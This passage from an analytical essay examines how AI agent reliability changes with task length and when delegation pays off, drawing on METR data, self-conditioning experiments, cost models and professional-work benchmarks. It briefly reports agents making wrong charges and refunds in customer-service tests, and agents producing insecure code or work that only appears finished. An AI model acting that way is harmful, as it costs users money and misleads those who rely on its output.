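When *k* is 1, this is the same as the half-life model. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, and when *k* is above 1, it rises. The fitted *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and it was 0.37 for humans. *k* barely changed as models improved. Better models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but it declined in much the same way, and this consistency across models convinced Ord.

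The table compares the three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 4.9 hours. The slope *β* of 0.77 is close to the 0.80 that *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which has about the same horizon.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 20-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life | 95 min | 4 min | 6% |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 0.77 | 49 min | 45 s | 25% |
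| Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | 44 min | 15 s | 20% |

All three models predict that the agent completes half of its five-hour tasks, but their predictions differ widely at the high success rates a cautious user would need. With a falling hazard, the agent succeeds more often on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and less often on short ones. The log-logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead. Yet in the fits Ord looked at, their 99% horizons, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time, differed by a factor of 20. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he concluded that nobody knows the 99% horizons.

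Opus 4.5's estimated *k* was about the same as other models', which bothered him. He had been quite sure it would be low, like humans', because the model had an excellent 50% horizon but an unremarkable 80% one, as a low *k* would produce. He tentatively attributed the result to noise.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

A more serious problem with the Weibull fits than noise is that METR never observes the same task at two lengths. If some tasks are easier per minute than others, the average hazard can appear to fall even if it doesn't fall within any single task.

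Suppose that at every task length, half of the tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task.

| Human time | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| 2 hours | 87% | 25% | 56% |
| 4 hours | 76% | 6% | 41% |
| 8 hours | 57% | 0.4% | 29% |

The averages in the last column fall more slowly than they would under a constant hazard, which would turn 72% at one hour into 26% at four hours and 7% at eight. By eight hours the agent has failed nearly all the hard tasks, so the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. Without the other columns, the averages could wrongly suggest that the agent makes fewer mistakes as it goes.

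Zhao, a researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, shows that this is always possible. Any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, with different rates for different tasks. It could also come from tasks whose hazards *rise*. A slope of *β* rules out only a within-task *k* smaller than *β*, however much data METR collects. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, varied the difficulty, and fitted a Weibull curve to the results. The fitted *k* was 0.53, lower than the values that had changed Ord's mind. (Ord's 2025 paper had warned of this effect in a footnote.)

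In principle, repeated runs can separate the two explanations. Suppose an agent runs each of the two-hour tasks in the example twice. The chance that both runs succeed is the average of 87% squared and 25% squared, which is 41%, the same as the success rate on four-hour tasks. The rates match because, with a constant hazard, two runs of a two-hour task carry as much risk as one run of a four-hour task of the same kind, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the hazard fell during a task, hours three and four would be safer than hours one and two, so a single four-hour run would succeed more often than both two-hour runs together, and if the hazard rose, it would succeed less often.

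We can test whether the hazard changes over the course of a task by finding the task length at which one run is as likely to succeed as two runs at the original length are to both succeed. That length is exactly double the original if the hazard is constant, more than double if it falls, and less than double if it rises.

Zhao applied this to METR's public records of individual runs. For GPT-5, on METR's older suite, the matching length was only about 1.2 times the original, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.1 to 1.45. The intervals for all five of the strongest models on that suite were below double, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR launched at different times. On the newer suite, that stricter comparison was possible for five strong models, and three of them were below double. A falling hazard would put a model's interval entirely above double, but this didn't happen for any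 model in the main analyses on either suite.

That directly challenges Ord's revision, but the case for a *rising* hazard is much weaker. It depends on the runs of a task being independent once the task's difficulty is fixed. If two runs fail because of the same server trouble, their agreement has nothing to do with the task, but it would look like a rising hazard in the test. The case also depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks being the same at every length, and on METR's log-logistic curve having the right shape. Nguyen and Fithian give some reason to doubt the shape, since they found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The result on the newer suite also depends on where the human times came from. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed people, none of the ten strongest models had an interval below double.

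The least plausible assumption seems to be that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a four-hour task. A four-hour programming job may involve a larger codebase and subtler bugs from the start. Zhao accepts that without this assumption, the result means only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for humans, which is close to the chess-rating view and doesn't describe how an agent's performance changes as it works.

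A task's difficulty also depends partly on the model attempting it. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs agree with one another more than a task's general difficulty can explain. A user therefore can't sort tasks into easy and hard in a way that holds for every model.

### The same task, made longer

The cleaner way to study the effect of length is to lengthen one kind of task. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a hundred five-letter words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

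The main test used models with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly, even over long runs, when that was all they had to do. They made mistakes when they had to look up numbers while also keeping track of a total.

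The models also made mistakes more often as they went on. Sinha and colleagues suspected that they were reacting to their own earlier mistakes, so they edited the conversation history. In some runs they replaced all of the model's previous answers with correct ones, and in others they made a chosen share of them wrong. With an error-free history, the largest models they tried, with over 200 billion parameters, were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on them. The more errors the researchers planted, the worse the models did, and larger models were just as susceptible. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which is another mistake when the text is already full of them.

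Self-conditioning starts only after a first error. If that error alone makes the task fail, self-conditioning doesn't change the outcome, so it matters most in tasks where the agent could still have recovered. It is almost the opposite of the repair in the hundred-step example, because an uncorrected error makes later errors more likely.

Models that reason before they answer don't seem to have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models never referred back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may be why. Other fixes worked less well. Telling models to recheck the total every turn helped some of them at first, but the checks filled the limited space models have for text, and the models made arithmetic errors in them. Deleting all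 but the most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add in one go. Without it, even very large models could add no more than six at 80% accuracy, while with it GPT-5 could add 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If errors were independent, that would be one error in about 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 1,900 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both models would score at least 99.9% on a test of single steps, so the difference between them would be hard to see.

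These findings make it harder to read Zhao's results as evidence that agents get worse as they work. o3 and GPT-5 both reason before they act, yet Zhao's test points to a rising hazard for both. If reasoning removes self-conditioning, the most likely explanation for those estimates is that METR's longer tasks are harder throughout. But the findings on reasoning come from adding up numbers, which is very different from software engineering. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed runs on three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that deciding which steps in such runs count as mistakes is subjective.

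*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, mostly from 2024, on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. In three tasks, the model tracks something, such as the balances of several accounts, through a list of instructions. In the fourth, it follows a hidden chain, using a tool to inspect each link to find the next. A constant chance of failure per step described the decline in success on longer tasks better than the alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

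The chain task is the most like an agent's real work, and a constant failure rate fits some models' results on it badly. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded at two and four steps and succeeded 87% of the time at eight. With a constant failure rate, it would have succeeded about 75% of the time at sixteen steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. Every reported success rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 attempts, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance.

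Mittal also reports that accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of a long run to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rate rises. The drop in accuracy doesn't quite establish this, because a hazard rate counts only runs that have not failed yet. Mittal finds that an agent rarely recovers after one error, so early errors could lower accuracy at the end of a run even if the chance of a first error never changed.

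Shortening the history helped in Sinha and colleagues' experiments but made results worse in Mittal's. Sinha and colleagues' models kept a running total, which needs only the previous answer. Mittal thinks the models in the later experiments did worse because they could no longer draw on their own earlier reasoning. Whether shortening the history helps seems to depend on how much of it the task still needs.

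Mittal gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% on benchmarks with 8 steps and 24% on those with 100. But raising 0.61 to the power of the number of steps gives only 2% at 8 steps and practically zero at 100. Mittal probably projected each combination of model and task separately and then averaged the results. For example, if one combination has a reliability of 0.99 per step and another has 0.23, their average is 0.61. At 8 steps the first succeeds 92% of the time and the second almost never, so the average success rate is 46%. At 100 steps the average is still 18%, all of it from the first combination. Mixing easy and hard tasks had the same effect in Zhao's argument. If so, the 24% is an average over models that nearly always fail and models that often succeed, and a team can't use it to predict how its own agent will do at 100 steps.

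### When longer tasks are not harder

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, used more realistic tasks but, like METR, had to compare different tasks at different lengths. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, for 23,392 runs in total. With a standard agent setup, the average success rate was 76% on tasks that would take a human up to five minutes, 60% on tasks of 5–30 minutes, 51% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52% on longer tasks.

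A single half-life could not produce the last two numbers, but differences between kinds of work could. On a score that gives credit for partly finished tasks, software engineering fell from 0.90 for the shortest group of tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while document processing barely changed, from 0.74 to 0.71. According to the paper, a document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only four to eight actions from an agent, because most of the person's time goes into reading. A software task of the same length needs 15–25. If errors accumulate per action, human time is the wrong measure of how long a document task is for an agent.

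Khanal and colleagues also argue that success falls *faster* than compounding would predict. Their main example is Qwen3 30B, which succeeded on 76% of the shortest tasks. Treating a task of 30 minutes to two hours as four short ones in a row gives a prediction of 33%, and the model managed 22%. But the same sum for all ten models gives the opposite picture, since eight of them beat the prediction, some by a wide margin. (A mixture of easy and hard tasks would push the results in that direction, so this doesn't show that errors fail to compound, either.)

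Some agents fail long tasks near the start. For GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had completed even one subtask rose from 1% in the group of shortest tasks to 25% in the group of longest, even though the easiest subtasks came first. The researchers take the rise as a sign that agents persist in early errors. That may be right, but an agent that fails on the first subtask hasn't had much time to accumulate errors. Part of the rise may come from a cap on how much text an agent could take in per run, which a task with many files would use up sooner. The rest seems to come from tasks that were too hard for the model from the beginning and also happened to be long.

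## How reliable must AI be before it is worth using?

An agent that completes half of its five-hour tasks could save or lose its user a lot of money, depending on what the work costs without the agent, how much it costs to check the agent's work, and what happens when a mistake goes unnoticed.

Suppose a person can do a task by hand at a cost of *W*. An AI attempt costs *c*, and checking the result costs *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the person redoes failures by hand. With probability *e*, an error slips past the check and causes an extra loss *X*, on top of the cost of redoing the work. The expected cost of delegating is then

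*c* + *k* + (1 − *p*)*W* + *eX*

Delegation pays when this is less than *W*, which simplifies to

*pW* > *c* + *k* + *eX*

Suppose a task costs $400 to do by hand. An AI attempt costs $10, checking it costs $50, and 2% of the time a missed error costs $5,000, which adds $100 on average. Each attempt therefore costs $160 on average, so delegation saves money if the AI succeeds more than 40% of the time ($160/$400). This means a model that fails at most of its attempts can still be worth using. But if checking costs $300, the average rises to $410, which is more than the task costs by hand, so no success rate is high enough.

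That last result depends on *e* staying at 2% however good the model gets. But when a model fails less often, the checker has fewer errors to miss. At the 40% threshold, the checker misses one failure in thirty. If that share stays the same as the model improves, delegation with a $300 check is worthwhile above a success rate of 84%. Above about 94%, the check costs more than the errors it would catch, so the user does better to skip it. With the $50 check, skipping makes sense only above 99%.

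Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it needs to be. They write that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it runs unattended. In the $400 example, such an agent saves about $280 per task if someone makes the $50 check and loses $150 per task if nobody does. Companies seem to have reached a similar conclusion. The online essay *AI's Reliability Gap* cites a February 2026 study by Pan and colleagues in which 68% of agents in real use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

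### Drafts, tested code and medical advice

The figures in this table are invented, but they show how much the required success rate depends on the job.

| Task | By hand (*W*) | Attempt (*c*) | Check (*k*) | Missed errors (*e*) | Extra loss (*X*) | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a routine letter | $40 | $1 | $5 | 1% | $200 | 20% |
| Fixing code that has good tests | $400 | $10 | $10 | 1% | $2,000 | 10% |
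| Answering a patient's question, checked by a doctor | $100 | $1 | $60 | 0.1% | $20,000 | 81% |
| Answering a patient's question, unchecked | $100 | $1 | none | every failure | $20,000 | 99.5% |

Someone who asks for a draft reads it anyway and can usually see whether it is any good. The rule overstates how reliable a draft needs to be, because it treats a failed attempt as worthless, when a half-good draft still saves some typing. The same applies to larger jobs. *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's list of its publications, reports that the research group tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's work in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee. Work below that standard can still be worth having if an employee can fix it faster than starting again.

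Code is cheap to check if someone has already written tests for it, but tests catch only the kinds of failure they cover. On SusVibes, a benchmark of 200 tasks built around real security holes in open-source projects, the best system wrote working code 73% of the time and secure code 29% of the time, *AI's Reliability Gap* reports. On at least 44% of the tasks, then, the code worked but was insecure. A programmer who relied on functional tests alone would have an *e* of at least 44% instead of the 1% in the table, and even a $1,000 loss from each hole would wipe out the gain. (Everyday code is probably safer, since the benchmark consists of tasks where security had already gone wrong once.)

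Errors in medical advice are harder for the recipient to notice. The same essay describes SciConBench, which compares AI summaries of medical evidence with Cochrane reviews, the standard expert summaries. Depending on the system, between 44% and 84% of the conclusions contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Most of those systems date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but these results fall far short of 99.5% reliability.

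Not all medical uses need that much reliability, though. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a survey of Claude users, one American freelancer said Claude had pieced together a medical history, which led to the right diagnosis after nine years of wrong ones. If a doctor tests such a suggestion before anyone acts on it, a wrong one wastes an appointment, while a correct one might bring years of better health, so even a 10% success rate could be worth having.

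### Trying again

With a perfect and cheap checker, a user can simply repeat a failed attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the user stops at the first success, the average number of attempts is 1/*p*, so a finished task costs (*c* + *k*)/*p* on average. At a 20% success rate, the code fix in the table would cost $100, which is $300 less than fixing it by hand, ignoring the errors that tests miss. Trying once and fixing the code by hand if that fails would save only $60 on average. Repeated attempts are especially useful for formal proofs, because a program can check each one for almost nothing.

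Retrying makes delegation more profitable but doesn't lower the success rate needed to break even. A finished task costs less than *W* exactly when *pW* is greater than *c* + *k*, which is the original rule when no errors are missed.

The checker also has to be more accurate when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the incorrect ones. If the model is right 20% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% are, because there are many more wrong answers for the checker to accept by mistake.

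Attempts at the same task are often far from independent, as METR's data showed, so a user can spend a lot of money on tasks the model will never solve. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks for agents working at a computer's command line, found that 83–99% of each model's spending went to such tasks. GPT-6 Astra spent an average of $101 on a task it solved and $664 on one it didn't. Successes also cost more the longer a run lasted, rising from about $90 each in the first hour to $708 in the third. Someone who could do the task by hand for $400 should usually stop the agent well before the third hour.

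A user can sometimes pay for a better attempt instead of more attempts. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given the original description of a software bug fixed it 47% of the time at low reasoning effort and 99% of the time at high effort. Rewriting the description as a structured specification worked just as well. On most of the study's five tasks, however, the agent nearly always succeeded without extra effort, so adding more could barely improve the results.

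### Picking the right answer

A model's best answer out of many is useful only if someone can recognize it. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured how much scores could rise if the best model or answer were always chosen. They ran 21 models ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks, covering code, medicine, reasoning and other subjects. The best single model for each benchmark averaged 82.4%. Sending each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly would raise the average to 88.8%. Having a perfect judge pick the best answer would raise it to 91.7% with one answer from each model, and to 95.2% with ten from each.

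The 82% in the paper's subtitle, *Benchmarks Miss 82% of Model Performance*, is the share of errors that disappear with ten answers per model and the perfect judge, averaged over the benchmarks. This average gives a lot of weight to easy benchmarks. On one set of Python problems, for example, the score rose from 97.4% to 100%, which counts as a 100% reduction in errors. Comparing the two average scores instead gives a 73% reduction.

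Those scores also include lucky guesses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one answer from each model was enough for a perfect score. But each question is multiple choice with four options, so at least one of 21 people who knew no science and guessed at random would be right 99.8% of the time. A proof or a working program is much harder to produce by luck, so the gains on coding benchmarks are better evidence of ability.

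These calculations also assume that the perfect judge is free. Generating ten answers per model raised the average cost of a question from 17 cents to $9.34, excluding the cost of judging. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make mistakes and cost money, and that their frontier isn't itself a way to deploy models. Even the smaller gain, from choosing a model before seeing its answer, depends on knowing how likely each model is to get each question right. Most of the team works at Martian, which sells software for choosing between models. The results set an upper limit on what such software could achieve, and a user with no good way to judge answers might get none of the gain.

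### Success every time

When nobody can tell which attempts are good, a system's usefulness depends on whether it succeeds every time. Researchers write *pass@k* for the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* for the chance that all of them do. *AI's Reliability Gap* gives the example of an 80% success rate, for which pass@4 is 99.8% and pass^4 is 41%.

Comparing a model's average score with its pass^k also shows whether its failures are concentrated in certain tasks. The essay gives results for two professional benchmarks. On TaxBench, which uses questions from real tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 78% on single attempts and 29% for five successes in a row. The second figure is almost exactly 78% to the fifth power, as we would expect if the model had the same chance of success on every question. On a banking version of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated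 customer service, GPT-5.5 scored about 37% on single attempts and 21% for four successes in a row. Equal chances on every task would have made the second figure only 2%, so the model must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

The banking model has a lower average but could be easier to use because, like the model that failed on the same fifty contracts every time, it mostly repeats its mistakes. A tax adviser would have to check everything the tax model produced. However, the adviser could ask it five times and take the majority answer, which would be right about 93% of the time if the attempts were independent. Voting works for a number, such as the tax owed, but is much harder to apply to five letters of advice. It would also do little for the banking model, which would mostly give the same wrong answers each time.

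### Knowing the average but not the task

The break-even rule depends on the success rate for the task at hand, but users usually know only an average, if that. Suppose an AI succeeds on 95% of the easy half of a worker's tasks and 45% of the hard half. Each task costs $400 by hand. Delegating it costs $240 for the attempt, the check and any missed errors, plus the $400 if the AI fails. On average, delegating an easy task then saves $140, and delegating a hard one loses $60. A worker who knows only the 70% average delegates everything and gains $40 per task. Delegating only the easy tasks would gain $70, averaged over all tasks. If the $240 rises to $300, delegating everything loses $20 per task, so the worker stops using the AI and gives up the $80 it would still save on each easy task.

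*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models this problem by arranging all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI has the right answers at points scattered randomly along the line and estimates the answers between them. For a task at distances *a* and *b* from the known points on either side, the expected squared error is *ab*/(*a* + *b*), which is largest in the middle of the gap. Users see the AI's answers but not where the gaps are.

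Gans compares AI to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres, where the longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but 80% of the walking distance is on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of 6 would therefore be wrong to rely on the 5-metre average. The spans represent gaps between the points the AI knows. In the full model, where those points are placed randomly, the average gap around a user's task is twice the overall average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap, but the largest gaps still contain the same share of tasks. This would explain why users keep running into surprising failures as models improve.

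The two averages differ only if a benchmark counts every gap equally, regardless of size. A benchmark that samples tasks as often as users encounter them would not have this bias. Developers also put a lot of effort into the tasks users request most, so users could encounter gaps less often than the model predicts. A more robust result is that someone who knows where the gaps are may benefit from an AI that isn't worth using without that knowledge. Gans shows that users learn where the gaps are slowly through experience if their tasks differ in many ways.

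A model's stated confidence can help users find its mistakes, but only if that confidence is higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. In the latest version of the study, recent models (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among them) are noticeably better calibrated than older ones. On customer-service tasks, recent models are also generally better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, they haven't improved at making this distinction, and some of the newest models are worse.

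In the same tests, agents coped well when the researchers made a fifth of tool calls fail, but many were sensitive to a simple rewording of the request. A user therefore can't assume that an agent that handled a request once will handle it again in different words. Agents now break rules less often, and the most common violations in the customer-service tests were wrong charges and refunds. *AI's Reliability Gap* cites the study's appendix, which reports that GPT-5.5 committed medium- or high-severity violations on 6% of tasks and Opus 4.7 on 12%. The test had only 26 tasks, and a language model judged the violations, so the difference between the two models may mean little.

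### What users worry about

For a survey in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by Claude, and 80,508 people from 159 countries took part. Unreliability was the most common worry, at 26.7%, ahead of jobs and the economy at 22.3% and the loss of human autonomy at 21.9%. This category covers hallucinations, inaccuracy, fake citations and a "verification burden defeating the purpose". In the break-even rule, that burden is a checking cost *k* close to the cost of doing the work by hand. The survey has no separate figure for it.

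The participants chose to take part, and Claude sorted their answers, counting some people under several worries. When asked, 81% also said AI had at some point taken a step towards what they wanted from it. People can evidently find AI unreliable and still find it worth using, as we would expect if the reliability needed for many everyday tasks is well below 100%.

Among the general public, the most common fear was instead job loss, at 64% in a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans that Anthropic (2026) conducted around the same time. The difference could be because regular users run into more mistakes, but the two surveys asked their questions differently, so the percentages aren't comparable.

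### The price of a finished task

Developers usually charge by the token, but the *c* in the break-even rule is the price of a whole attempt, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gave several models the same data-analysis work, and their average cost ranged from $0.055 for a GLM model to $8.46 for Astra. Small changes in an agent's setup also affected the cost. When GPT-5.5 compressed its working history, its cost per task rose from $0.34 to $2.67 because it kept re-checking its work.

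*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of running models on benchmarks by multiplying the tokens they used by the cheapest available prices. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year for the most cost-efficient models, though the coding estimate is uncertain because it uses only 21 data points. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond accompanied higher spending.

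Most models on the market cost more than the cheapest model that matches their score, so a broader price index falls more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that the price per token for a given level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10–59%. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price, and the price did not measurably fall in the first seven months of 2026. Other reasonable ways of measuring capability give central estimates from 29% to 59% a year.

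Zhu's first version, from August 2026, also included a result for the price per completed task, but he withdrew that result in November. His three revised estimates disagree on whether the price rose or fell, and all their intervals include zero. The main problem is that his source counted the tokens each model used per task only once, in summer 2026, so he had to apply those counts to earlier months. Zhu also cites Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, who found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. His data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind their estimate, so they neither support nor contradict it. Completing a task has probably become much cheaper for people who switch to the cheapest adequate model, but nobody has shown this for the market as a whole.

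For many office tasks, cheaper attempts would do little to lower the required success rate. In the $400 example, a tenfold fall in the price of an attempt lowers it only from 40% to 38%, whereas halving the cost of checking lowers it to 34%. In long agent runs, though, the attempt itself can be the largest expense. On *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra solved the most tasks but cost $838 per solved task, including failed attempts, compared with $19 for Tencent's Hunyuan hy4. Astra is worth its price only on tasks that cheaper models can't do and that would cost more than $838 to have a person do.

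## Do test results hold up in real work?

Users deciding whether to delegate a task need to know how often the AI succeeds at similar work. Most success rates so far come from tasks that researchers designed for automatic scoring. Evidence closer to ordinary jobs comes from work samples graded by experts, complete projects that clients once paid for, and records of what agents do inside companies. The results vary widely. In 2025, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of comparisons, while the best agent on a set of freelance projects produced acceptable work for 2.5% of them. A year later, OpenAI's agents completed about a third of half-day research tasks without help.

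### Work samples graded by experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. It includes about five occupations from each sector, those with the highest total wages among the ones where at least 60% of the work is digital. People in the 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year.

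Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet, slide deck or other product that the professional delivered. The average task takes an expert seven hours. About five people reviewed each task before it entered the benchmark.

For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, one of them by the human professional. Each comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for almost 2,000 comparisons per model. Experts judged the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, to be better than the professional's or equally good in 47.6% of comparisons.

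A win-or-tie rate makes a model sound a little closer to parity than it is, because ties count in its favor. If two equally good professionals tied in 20% of comparisons, each would win 40%, so each would win or tie 60% of the time. A model that scores 50% is therefore still behind, unless there are no ties.

A win also doesn't mean that the work is usable. The expert only picks the better deliverable, so both could be bad, or the losing one could be good enough to send to a client. Two experts who graded the same pair agreed only 71% of the time. The comparison was also not completely blind, since OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

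Many of the models' losses had little to do with professional expertise. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions, and GPT-5 because of its formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to convert its files to images and look at them before finishing, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by five percentage points, but 64% of its slide decks still had serious formatting errors, down from 86%.

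GDPval is also easier than a job because each request contains everything the model needs. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends on private data, a company's own software, unwritten knowledge or talking to other people. When they gave GPT-5 less context, it did worse. Wan and colleagues point out that GDPval covers 44 occupations, less than 5% of those in the US. They still consider its tasks better than their own, which language models wrote. They estimate that GDPval's requests cost over $500,000 to produce, compared with less than $1,000 for theirs.

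OpenAI has since built a second version of the benchmark from longer projects in consulting, finance, design and similar fields. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, and that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. Models are evidently still improving at this kind of work. But the new tasks are different and harder, so these gains can't be added to the 2025 scores, and nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the test because the benchmark is internal.

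### Complete freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings, video games, audio editing and data analysis. Half of them took the freelancer more than about 11 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.

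The best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5, which made the fewest instruction-following mistakes of the four models GDPval analysed, passed 1.7%. These results are for agents from autumn 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current agents can do.

Models from the same few months nearly matched professionals on GDPval but failed almost completely on the freelance projects, partly because the two tests involve different kinds of work. GDPval has many reports, spreadsheets and slide decks, which language models can produce by writing text or code. Many of the freelance projects require the agent to operate design software, or to notice by eye or ear that an animation stutters or a voice is out of sync.

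Another reason is that a project fails if any important piece of it fails. Suppose a client orders five items, and the agent has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If the five are independent, the agent completes the whole order correctly about 3% of the time. An expert comparing single items would still rate the agent as good as a professional in about half of cases. Both figures would be correct, but the 50% matters more if the client wants drafts to edit, and the 3% matters more if the client wants to forward the order without checking it.

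The distinction probably still matters for newer models. Epoch AI tried six of them on its staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, even though some came from the model families that lead the benchmarks.

### Records from inside OpenAI

In both tests, someone wrote out the whole task before the AI saw it. OpenAI's internal records cover requests that its own researchers typed during their workday. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for January to July, and in November it published a second set that runs to October.

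OpenAI's September figures rely on an AI classifier to judge success. OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would have needed, not by how long the agent took. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on the chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. A task could count as a success even if the agent had help, as it did in most of the longer successful tasks.

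The November figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own. OpenAI estimates that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The odds of success (successes per failure) nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and grew by a factor of more than 3.5 for the longer ones.

Success depends heavily on the kind of work:

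| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and the others come from OpenAI's summary. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates between August and October for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

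This variation makes the overall trend harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. Suppose they gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code. If monitoring grew from a quarter of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 39% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warns that part of the actual rise may come from a change in what its researchers delegate.

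The selection could also hide some of the progress. As agents improve, people try harder tasks of the same length, which lowers the success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October the average researcher was running agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day, 11 times as much as in May. With such an increase, researchers were probably not limiting agents to the tasks that suited them best. Easier tasks therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the rise, though only repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new model could rule that out.

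Leaving out uncertain outcomes adds another source of error. If the classifier could not judge a fifth of the two-to-four-hour tasks, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%, depending on how those tasks turned out. The classifier may also count some flawed work as successful. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents need close supervision because work that appears finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

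### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

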